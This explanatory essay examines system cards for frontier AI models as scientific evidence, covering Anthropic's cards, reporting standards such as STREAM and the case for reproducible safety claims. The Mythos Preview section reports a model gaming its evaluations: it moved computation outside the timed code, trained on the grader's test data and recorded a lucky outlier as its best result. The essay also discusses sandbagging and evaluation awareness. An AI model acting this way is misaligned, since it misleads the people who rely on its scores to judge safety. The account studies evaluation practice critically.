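# System cards as scientific evidence about frontier AI models, and what they are for

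## What a system card is and what it means to check one

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new AI model. It describes how the developer tested the model, what risks the developer found, which safeguards it added and why it judged the release acceptable. Some developers call it a model card or a safety report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all publish them. Developers typically run most of the tests themselves, on models whose training data and internals they keep private. A reader who doubts a result must therefore first work out what checking it would involve.

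### From model card to system card

The system card began as a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that anyone releasing a trained machine-learning model should attach a record of one or two pages. It compared this record to the datasheet that comes with an electronic component and gives its performance under set test conditions. Machine learning had nothing similar, and errors came to light only once people were using the products. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

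The proposed card has nine sections. The first two cover basic details of the model (who built it, when, which version) and its intended use, including uses the developer considers out of scope. A section on "factors" lists the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary, and one on metrics explains the choice of measures. The remaining sections cover the evaluation data, the training data, the quantitative results, ethical considerations and caveats. The results are the most important section. Because an overall accuracy figure can hide a failure on a small group, Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by group, such as age or sex, and then by combinations of groups. They illustrate the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired many women and many Black people, but missed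 that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories. The paper's two worked examples are a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments, each built for a single narrow task.

When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data, and they did not ask anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. They also did not provide for anyone other than a card's author to vouch for its contents. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it.

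OpenAI broadened the model card when it published system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and its language model GPT-4 in 2023. According to Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, a model card covers only the model, while a system card also covers the broader system in which people use it. That system includes parts outside the model, such as the fixed instructions that xAI places before every request and its filter on users' inputs, both listed in the *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025).

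These additions can matter more than the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for customers Anthropic has vetted. A 2019-style model card could treat the two as one model, but a system card has to separate them because someone with bad intentions can get different things out of each.

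Covering a wider subject made the documents longer. In the table below, the figures for OpenAI come from Khuu and colleagues, and the figure for Claude 3.5 comes from Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, gives the lengths of Google's two documents on Gemini 4 Argon and, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the length of that model's card. The other two figures are the last page numbers in the tables of contents of the Fable 5.1 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

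| Model | Published | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1 page |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 60 pages |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 6 pages of assessment |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | just over 60 pages |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 5 pages |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 pages |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | contents run to page 245 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | contents run to page 210 |
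| Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | model card of 14 pages, safety and security report of 217 |

The growth is uneven, since the GPT-5.1 document is five pages long, and companies use different labels. Google uses "model card" for a brief overview of the training sources, benchmarks, intended uses and known limitations, and puts the detailed risk assessment of Argon in the separate report. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) made a similar distinction a year earlier between model cards and technical reports, which it describes as "similar to academic papers".

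A longer system card does not always contain more information. In the Argon report, thezvi often found scores with no way to tell what they meant. He complained that in several places in the 150 pages on Opus 4.5, Anthropic described a test, said it had learned a lot, and withheld the result.

### The card, the safety framework and the risk report

System cards rely on two other kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, which lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each (the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary) and specifies those safeguards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. In a risk report, a developer periodically assesses the risk from all its current models together, whereas a system card covers one release.

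Anthropic's RSP links its risk reports to its system cards. Under the version in force since early 2026, the company publishes risk reports regularly. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also explain publicly how the new model changes the analysis, in the system card or elsewhere. The Mythos Preview card was the first Anthropic wrote under these rules.

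A reader who has only the card may therefore miss the grounds for some of its conclusions. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, which it discusses in its August 2026 risk report. Similarly, several of the safety requirements that Khuu and colleagues drew from OpenAI's GPT-5 card make sense only when read with the Preparedness Framework.

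The framework does not determine every release decision either. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said in a footnote that the RSP had not required it to do so.

### Inside the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model begins with the tests the RSP calls for, as did the Fable 5.1 card three weeks earlier.

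The chemical and biological tests come first. Anthropic distinguishes CB-1, a capability concerning known weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 and lacking CB-2, and it argues this mostly by comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across Anthropic's tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Because of this classification, Opus 5.5 gets the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anyone who wants to examine the reasoning has to go back to the earlier card, where the relevant tests include designing RNA sequences and predicting how well the shell of a virus will package its contents. Anthropic said there that it held the judgment on CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and that uncertainty also applies to its judgment on Opus 5.5.

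Anthropic also considers whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. It reports that the model is far from substituting for its scientists and engineers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. Only Anthropic has the data behind those measures. It also says that external testing was consistent with its conclusion.

The external tester was METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do. METR (2026) had ten business days of access through the API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. It set five tasks, one of them a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR was not paid. It drafted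 the summary in the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. So "consistent with" is fair, but weaker than a hurried reader might think, because METR gathered evidence about capability and left the judgment about the threshold to Anthropic.

Anthropic keeps the August risk report's "low" rating for misalignment. Its most comprehensive alignment test, which it calls an automated behavioral audit, puts the model through simulated situations and scores what it does. (Below, "audit" means an examination by outsiders.) *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions thousands of scenarios, while *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number at roughly 2,000. Opus 5.5 got the best scores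 of any model so far. Anthropic had also broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modeled on real incidents. How far the scores can be trusted depends partly on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognizes the simulation may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

The cybersecurity part covers what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all of Anthropic's internal tests, and Anthropic saw no indication that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. The safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, but for now Anthropic has set them to block more than necessary as a margin against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards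 for autonomous AI* (2026), the system reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, an older model. This makes the product hard to describe with a single score, because a customer who asks Opus 5.5 for help with security work will usually get an answer from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic next reports on the model's ordinary conduct, using its standard tests of harmful requests, child safety, mental health and political even-handedness. Compared with its predecessor, Opus 5, the results were mixed. The model did better in longer conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

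For the tests of agents, in which a model takes actions through software instead of only answering, Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 in its coding tool and in computer-use settings without the extra safeguards that customers' sessions have. Without them, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious ones least often. For a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic switched to a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Both choices make sense for finding out how the model behaves without safeguards, but the results are for configurations that customers never use.

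The Fable 5.1 card also has chapters on general capabilities and on model welfare. The welfare chapter is based partly on automated interviews with the model about its circumstances. The capability results for Opus 5.5 include Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of multi-step professional work at the command line. Such results matter mainly to people choosing which model to buy.

The developer does most of this work itself. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. For Opus 5.5, it names two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design.

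### What a score belongs to

Every score in a card comes from a particular version of the model, run in a particular way. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during or after training (Anthropic says "snapshot"). Anthropic tests the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise, but the Mythos Preview card also includes findings about earlier ones. xAI ran all its tests of Grok 4 Fast on a "near-final release checkpoint", which is close to but not exactly the model customers received.

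The harness is the software, tools and settings through which a tester runs the model. It can have a large effect on results. Help Net Security quotes a Deloitte Consulting executive whose company found that Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting caught 72% of known bugs in code reviews, against 56% for Opus 5 at high effort. Readers need to know the effort settings to interpret or repeat that comparison.

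Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. It matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. A model may score low because it lacks the skill, but also because it refused the task, lacked a tool it needed, or deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing the helpful-only variant deals with refusals, but the other explanations take more work to rule out. Readers need to know how much of that work the tester did before they treat a low score as reassuring.

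### Four ways to check a card

The easiest check is to read the card for consistency, looking at whether its claims agree with one another and whether each has evidence behind it. Khuu and colleagues did this systematically with the GPT-5 card. Two annotators collected its claims and settled them with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. They found 74 claims and traced them to 22 implicit requirements. Twenty-nine of the claims supported one requirement, on biological and chemical capability, and one claim supported the requirement that the model be fair. The only statement they found about users' emotional dependency was that OpenAI intended to do further research.

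A false statement can be consistent with the rest of a system card, so reading the card won't always reveal it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this to say that it had trained on a mixture that also included the public test set, although the reported scores came from a separate set that it had kept out of training. No outsider could have found the mistake by reading the card. Other corrections were smaller. Anthropic changed one score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%, and a day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, it removed a quotation that had come from a different model.

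Reproducing a result means rerunning the same test on the same model and getting a consistent result. This requires the same checkpoint, test questions, harness and settings. An outsider with an ordinary account can't rerun the agent tests of Opus 5.5, because Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that ordinary accounts have. The system can also change after the card comes out. The list of changes in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* shows that Anthropic altered one of the model's safeguards after release and revised the card to match. Someone who repeated a test a month later might have been testing a different system under the same name.

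Replicating a finding means reaching the same conclusion with a new test or new data. METR's work on Opus 5.5 comes closer to this than to reproduction, since METR used its own tasks to examine a question Anthropic had also examined. One kind of check can succeed without the other. If a test was a poor measure of the danger, rerunning it may give exactly the reported score without making the conclusion any less doubtful. A new test may support a conclusion even if nobody else ever sees the original data.

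An audit is an examination by outsiders to whom the developer gives non-public access, usually under confidentiality. An auditor might inspect Anthropic's internal figures on the pace of its research, which the public could not check by rerunning tests. The public then has to rely on the auditor's competence and independence. METR's access before release was somewhat like an audit, but sending requests to a model for ten days is much more limited than seeing a company's records.

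Peer review is another kind of check, and the one many people have in mind when they call something scientific. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who judge whether the methods suit the question and whether the evidence supports the claims. They may demand further analysis or recommend rejection. They mostly check the paper for consistency, since they seldom rerun the work and generally take the data as reported. A paper can therefore pass peer review and still fail to replicate in another laboratory.

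System cards do not go through journal review, and the reviews they get instead are unusual. The alignment chapter of the Fable 5.1 card has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", so one of the reviewers is an Anthropic model. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could edit the summary written by METR, its examiner, subject to METR's approval. This reverses journal review, where a referee can ask authors to change their text.

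People disagree about what kind of document a system card is. Some see it as a scientific report, or as something that could become one if developers followed reporting standards. Critics answer that it is a set of claims nobody outside the developer can check. Others see it as a disclosure to regulators, customers and investors, which some laws now require, or as the developer's argument that the model is fit to release. They differ on whether outsiders can rerun the tests, whether getting the same result again would support the safety conclusion, and whether reviewers with inside access can take the place of public reproduction.

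## The view that a system card can be a scientific report

Some people treat system cards as science because developers run experiments, compare groups, estimate uncertainty and publish results that reflect badly on their own models. People who hold this view accept that the cards leave a lot out, but they see this as a fault in reporting, which other fields have reduced by agreeing on what every paper must contain.

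### Experiments and admissions in the Mythos Preview card

One experiment in the Mythos Preview card looks much like a journal study. Anthropic tested whether the model could help biologists write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The participants had PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defense, and each had 16 hours. Six had only the internet, ten worked with Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve worked with a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. Graders marked the protocols against a rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group. Anthropic would have called an average below 1.8 notable, but even the best single protocol had two critical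 failures.

Anthropic published the group sizes and time limits, so a reader can question the trial as a referee would. The groups are small. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain the difference, or it may be chance. In its account of the trial, Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned people to groups at random, or whether it chose the bar of 1.8 before it saw the results.

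Other parts of the card have similar features. Anthropic compared the model with 57 people who had attempted the same biological sequence design task, using unpublished data that the model could not have seen in training. To find out whether its models were improving faster than before, it combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score for each model. It recalculated the scores 100 times, using a random 80% of the benchmarks each time, to get error bars. The pace of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the earlier period from the later one. It published the whole range and warned that a different choice of benchmarks could change the model's score.

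Anthropic also reports things it might have preferred to leave out. Late in its evaluations, it discovered oversights that could have made it underestimate the model. A bug had restricted some models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once, so Anthropic reran the affected tests on Opus 4.6 and updated the scores. Mythos Preview cheated on two research tasks in ways Anthropic had not seen before in those tests. It moved the computation outside the timed part of the program in one task, and found the grader's test data and trained on it in the other. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the final scores. In a separate task to speed up some code, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky outlier as its new best result.

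These findings make it hard to dismiss the card as publicity. They are weaker evidence that the card is complete, because readers see only the faults that Anthropic found and chose to publish. Among the published faults, a story about cheating on a timing test is embarrassing but doesn't threaten the decision about the model. Anthropic's admission that its assessments rely more and more on subjective judgment is more damaging. The model had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked a dangerous skill.

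One replacement for those tests was a survey of 18 staff. One respondent thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had for the previous model. This time it published the answers without that discussion and stated its suspicion, so readers can see both the raw result and the direction in which the company was inclined to adjust it.

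Most outsiders have no substitute for this material. Because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, most researchers could not run their own tests on it. Even when a model is about to be released generally, its card covers a period before the public has access. Rejecting the card because it falls short of a journal article would leave most researchers with very little to study.

### The STREAM standard

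In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability. They observe that many reports of such tests omit basic details of method, even though developers often present them in the style of scientific preprints and companies say they treat safety as a science. They cite other fields' responses to similar problems, such as the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials and a reproducibility checklist for machine-learning papers. They revised their draft after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

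STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. Its first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring scheme. It does not fully cover trials with human participants, such as the virology experiment, or red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model.

| Category | Number of criteria | An example of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
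| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How far human graders agreed with one another |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The number and qualifications of the people in a human comparison group |
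| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have led to a different conclusion |

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample passage for each criterion, using imaginary models. In the passage on ruling out a capability, a developer registers in advance how it will interpret results from a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. It will treat a lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because choosing from a list of answers is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would call for more testing. Without this explanation, readers would not know what to conclude from a score of 55% or 65%.

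Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum, a full point for meeting both, and nothing otherwise. For the criterion on model versions, the minimum is to state which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether its safeguards were in place. To get full credit, a developer that tested only earlier or alternative versions must also estimate how their capabilities differ from those of the released model. Anthropic did something like this for the virology trial, where it used an earlier snapshot and explained that automated tests had shown comparable capabilities.

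Only information in the report itself counts toward its score. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find the evidence in one place. They make an exception for details that could help someone build a weapon. A developer can leave these out without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that body's statement about them.

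A STREAM score measures only how well a developer has reported its tests. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can satisfy the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. They also say that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

### Three reports measured against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available, so reporting across the industry is probably worse than the results suggest. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the reporting independently before all three authors settled the disagreements. They then sent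 their judgments to the companies for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that others might reasonably score some items differently.

They first scored each criterion by its best treatment anywhere in the three reports. By that measure, the developers together at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. No company did nearly as well on any one test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

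Much of the shortfall looks easy to fix, because one company often included what another left out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the same virology test, made by the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse.

No developer met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that security and commercial secrecy may explain some of the gaps. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how the results would combine to change its overall verdict. Anthropic came closer to this a year later in the Mythos Preview card. It would have counted top marks for usefulness from at least a third of its expert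 red-teamers, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of CB-2, the capability concerning novel weapons, but none of them gave the model that mark.

Omissions like these can hide important results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not what level it had reached. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is loose because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, readers would judge the risk very differently if they knew the model was about as good as a specialist, rather than only that it was better than the last Gemini.

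Readers of Anthropic's report could not tell whether its private set of 33 questions about biological weapons required recalling facts or planning a procedure. One example question, with the dangerous words blacked out, would have made this much clearer.

The o3 report is a harder case for the view that better reporting is enough. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have hit its ceiling and hidden the improvement. OpenAI stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. A fuller report could have warned readers that the easier version might understate progress, but showing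 that o3 had improved required a different test.

### Who did the testing, and on what terms

A reader who knows exactly how a test was run may still want to know who ran it and what they stood to gain. In *Audit Cards*, published a few months before STREAM, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a format for reporting this information. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model, including one by its developer. They want evaluators to justify their choices, state their assumptions, acknowledge limitations and report six kinds of context.

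To see how much of this was already common practice, they scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside groups. Each report got 2 points for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for omitting it.

| Context | What the evaluator should report | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
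| What | The scope and purpose of the evaluation, and when it will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | The evaluators' access to the model, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the evaluators, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Any independent review, and how readers can seek corrections | 1.10 |

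The reports described the test much better than the circumstances around it. Only three of the 20 included any information about conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organization chose its evaluators. Even those three mostly covered the people who supplied human comparison scores, with little about the evaluators themselves. None gave criteria for when its findings would become obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model. This is a serious gap for system cards, since developers sometimes change a product after publishing its card. Reporting also varied within companies. Two of the documents, both published by Google in December 2024, averaged 1.44 and 0.56 across all the items in the survey.

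The scores are coarse, and like STREAM's, they reward disclosure. A report could get full marks for review by stating that no review had taken place and justifying its absence. But such disclosure can change how a reader interprets a result. METR disclosed the terms of its work on Opus 5.5, and without knowing them a reader would probably give its findings too much weight or too little.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) add a short, standardized summary and a procedure for disputing a developer's claims. The summary lists each benchmark with its score, its metric and how the tester prompted the model. When they tried to fill one in for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but could not establish the metric for any of them. Under the dispute procedure, the developer would name a team to receive challenges, publish deadlines for its replies and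 correct the report when a challenge was valid. They say the format's usefulness still needs testing.

### Corrections

Scientists are supposed to correct their published errors, and Anthropic does this in a changelog at the front of its cards. The Mythos Preview card came out on April 7, 2026, and its changelog has four entries dated the next day. Anthropic fixed typos in two model names and renamed its capability score, which readers could have confused with a public index. It removed a misattributed quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, had assessed the model's welfare, and Anthropic corrected its account of the findings to match the latest version of the group's report.

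The quotation appeared among anecdotes about the model's behavior, so no safety conclusion depended on it. But the error shows that Anthropic lost track of which model had produced a piece of text, and every comparison between models in a card depends on getting that right. The mistake about Eleos is more troubling for anyone who relies on the card for independent opinion. Readers on the first day got Eleos's findings through Anthropic, whose version was wrong or out of date. Eleos had its own report to compare with the card, but most of Anthropic's in-house tests have no second document.

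Anthropic does not explain how these errors arose. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually write their reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely.

Anthropic made the corrections quickly and publicly, but the entries describing them contain little detail. The entry about Eleos lists the section numbers but not what was wrong, so a reader would need the original file to learn whether the error had made the model look better or worse. Anthropic gave more detail about the bug that restricted models' text, including the cause, the model it retested, and a statement that its earlier conclusions still held.

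The changelog omits a more substantial correction. In a paragraph about tests it had left out, Anthropic says it dropped a set of short computational biology tasks because of new concerns about how it had specified and scored them. Reed and colleagues had graded Anthropic's reporting of that same test in the Opus 4 report a year earlier. Anthropic adds that the test had played only a very limited role in its past assessments. Even so, this kind of correction matters most to the scientific view, because the developer found a fault in its own measurement.

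The number of corrections is weak evidence of a card's quality, since a long changelog can come from careless writing or from thorough checking afterwards. A card with no changelog may contain errors that nobody has noticed.

### What a complete report leaves open

One objection is that a developer could report everything a standard requires and still leave readers unable to check it. McCaslin and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate every result, because the developer may have used private versions of models, software or tests. Staufer and colleagues also accept that it is still hard to verify whether evaluators' disclosures are accurate. They reply that other fields face fraud too, and deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

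The Mythos Preview card shows how much can depend on evidence that readers never see. Anthropic had found that its models were improving faster than before. If AI was doing enough of the research to double the pace of progress, the model might have crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information. Under STREAM's rule for sensitive details, a statement from such reviewers might earn full credit, but the public would still have to rely on their judgment.

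Anthropic's main reason for concluding that the model was below the threshold is even harder to put into a report. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes the final determination, judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, based on employees' accounts and on watching research at the company. Anthropic illustrates this with a few of the model's failures and admits that the basis for the judgment is hard to convey. A standard for benchmarks would help little, because the model had already passed the thresholds on nearly all the benchmarks meant to rule out the capability.

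Supporters of reporting standards can answer that medical journals publish trials without giving readers the patients' records. CONSORT helps readers judge whether a trial could support its conclusion, even though it doesn't enable them to rerun the trial. This is a good defense of the virology experiment, where the group sizes, time limits and grading scheme all help a specialist decide how much to believe, but a poor one of the interviews, since Anthropic tells readers almost nothing about them beyond the conclusion.

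A reporting standard can make omissions easy to spot and commit a developer to definite statements that later evidence might contradict, but it can't by itself establish that those statements are true. McCaslin and colleagues mention two companies that misled the public about safety. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. A good checklist might have drawn attention to a gap in Merck's data, but it probably wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, which could have completed every item without disclosing that it had rigged the tests.

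## The view that a system card is not science because others cannot check it

A test is much harder to rig when outsiders can run it themselves. Critics of system cards therefore hold that a result becomes scientific evidence only when people outside the company can check it. Until then, they regard a card of any length as only the company's word about its own product.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), computer scientists at Oxford, set out a detailed version of this argument in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to stop treating a claim about an advanced model's safety as strong evidence unless someone independent can examine the basis for it.

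### Scores and safety claims

The argument depends on a distinction between descriptive and normative statements. "The model refused 94% of the harmful requests" is descriptive because it reports what happened in a test. "The model is safe enough to release" is normative because it includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. To infer the second statement from the first, a reader needs a reason to think that refusing 94% is enough and that the test used the right requests.

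The wording of a sentence doesn't always show whether it makes a safety claim, so Vishwarupe and colleagues look at how authors use a number. A refusal rate becomes a safety claim if the authors cite it to argue that a model is below a threshold, has adequate safeguards or is fit to release. The rules Vishwarupe and colleagues propose don't cover benchmark scores that aren't used to support such a conclusion.

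The rules would cover models above the computing thresholds in EU and Californian law (10²⁵ and 10²⁶ training operations). They would also cover any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous capabilities, including autonomous hacking and strategic deception, whatever the model's size or the test's result. Without this second condition, a company could avoid the rules by training a small but dangerous model.

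The paper sorts safety claims into five main types.

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What developers usually leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, scoring rules, judging procedure and model version | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment | Training on human feedback cut toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the model before this training, the reward model that scored its answers, and the test software | The reward model and the test software |
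| Red-teaming | Outside testers found no uplift above the threshold | The test procedure, the threshold and the reason for it, and the range of the test | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts | The jailbreaks, the written principles behind the training, the scoring rules and the checkpoint | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
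| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the assessment, the testers' qualifications and the scoring criteria | A clear method, and any access for independent testers |

The claim about critical infrastructure is the least like a score. An outsider can check a refusal rate by sending the same prompts and counting the refusals. To check "low risk", they would have to know which attacks the testers tried and how skilled the testers were. They would also have to know how the developer got from the findings to a rating of "low", because two teams could agree on every test result and still rate the risk differently.

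### The most consequential claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, researchers expect more openness from each other as a claim becomes more important. They think the reverse often happens with the safety of advanced models, which they call an "evidential inversion". Ordinary image-recognition papers come with their code, their trained model and a fixed set of test pictures. The questions in general-knowledge benchmarks are often public. Developers tend to publish a summary figure for tests of harmful requests, and a few paragraphs without the procedure for red-teaming on weapons. When a developer concludes in a model card that the overall risk is acceptable, outsiders usually can't trace the method at all.

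This ranking is a judgment, informed by surveys such as the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 points out of 100. Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. A conclusion about overall risk combines many tests with several people's judgment, and nobody can rerun a judgment as they can rerun a test. An engineer's opinion that a bridge is safe is also harder to reproduce than a strength test on its steel. But this doesn't explain why developers leave out the test procedure or the reason for a threshold, which they could write down.

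Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the thesis because Anthropic disclosed so much about it. Anthropic published its own reports, and the UK government's AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the model independently. Vishwarupe and colleagues still found that Anthropic had redacted important sections of the risk report and relied largely on internal methods for its capability tests. Outsiders could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

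Anthropic can make a test reproducible. For one evaluation, it used a fixed index of about 100,000 human-verified web documents so that later testers could search the same material. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that reproducibility is possible but optional. A company's safety framework may also leave it optional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point. The developer had promised to publish key evaluation materials and consult outside experts, but had not committed to letting third parties reproduce or audit its results.

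### Making the claim fit the evidence

Under the Oxford proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper and the material needed to check it. For each claim, they would state which checkpoint they tested, whether the test ran offline or in a live product, which other software was running, and what remained uncertain. They would then assign the claim to one of three tiers.

In the public tier, which is the default, authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, with enough instructions for others to rerun the test, and the claim gets full weight. If publication would create a real danger, the claim goes into the controlled tier, where a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. Readers get a summary, the reasons for any redactions and a statement from the reviewers, and the claim counts as strong but qualified.

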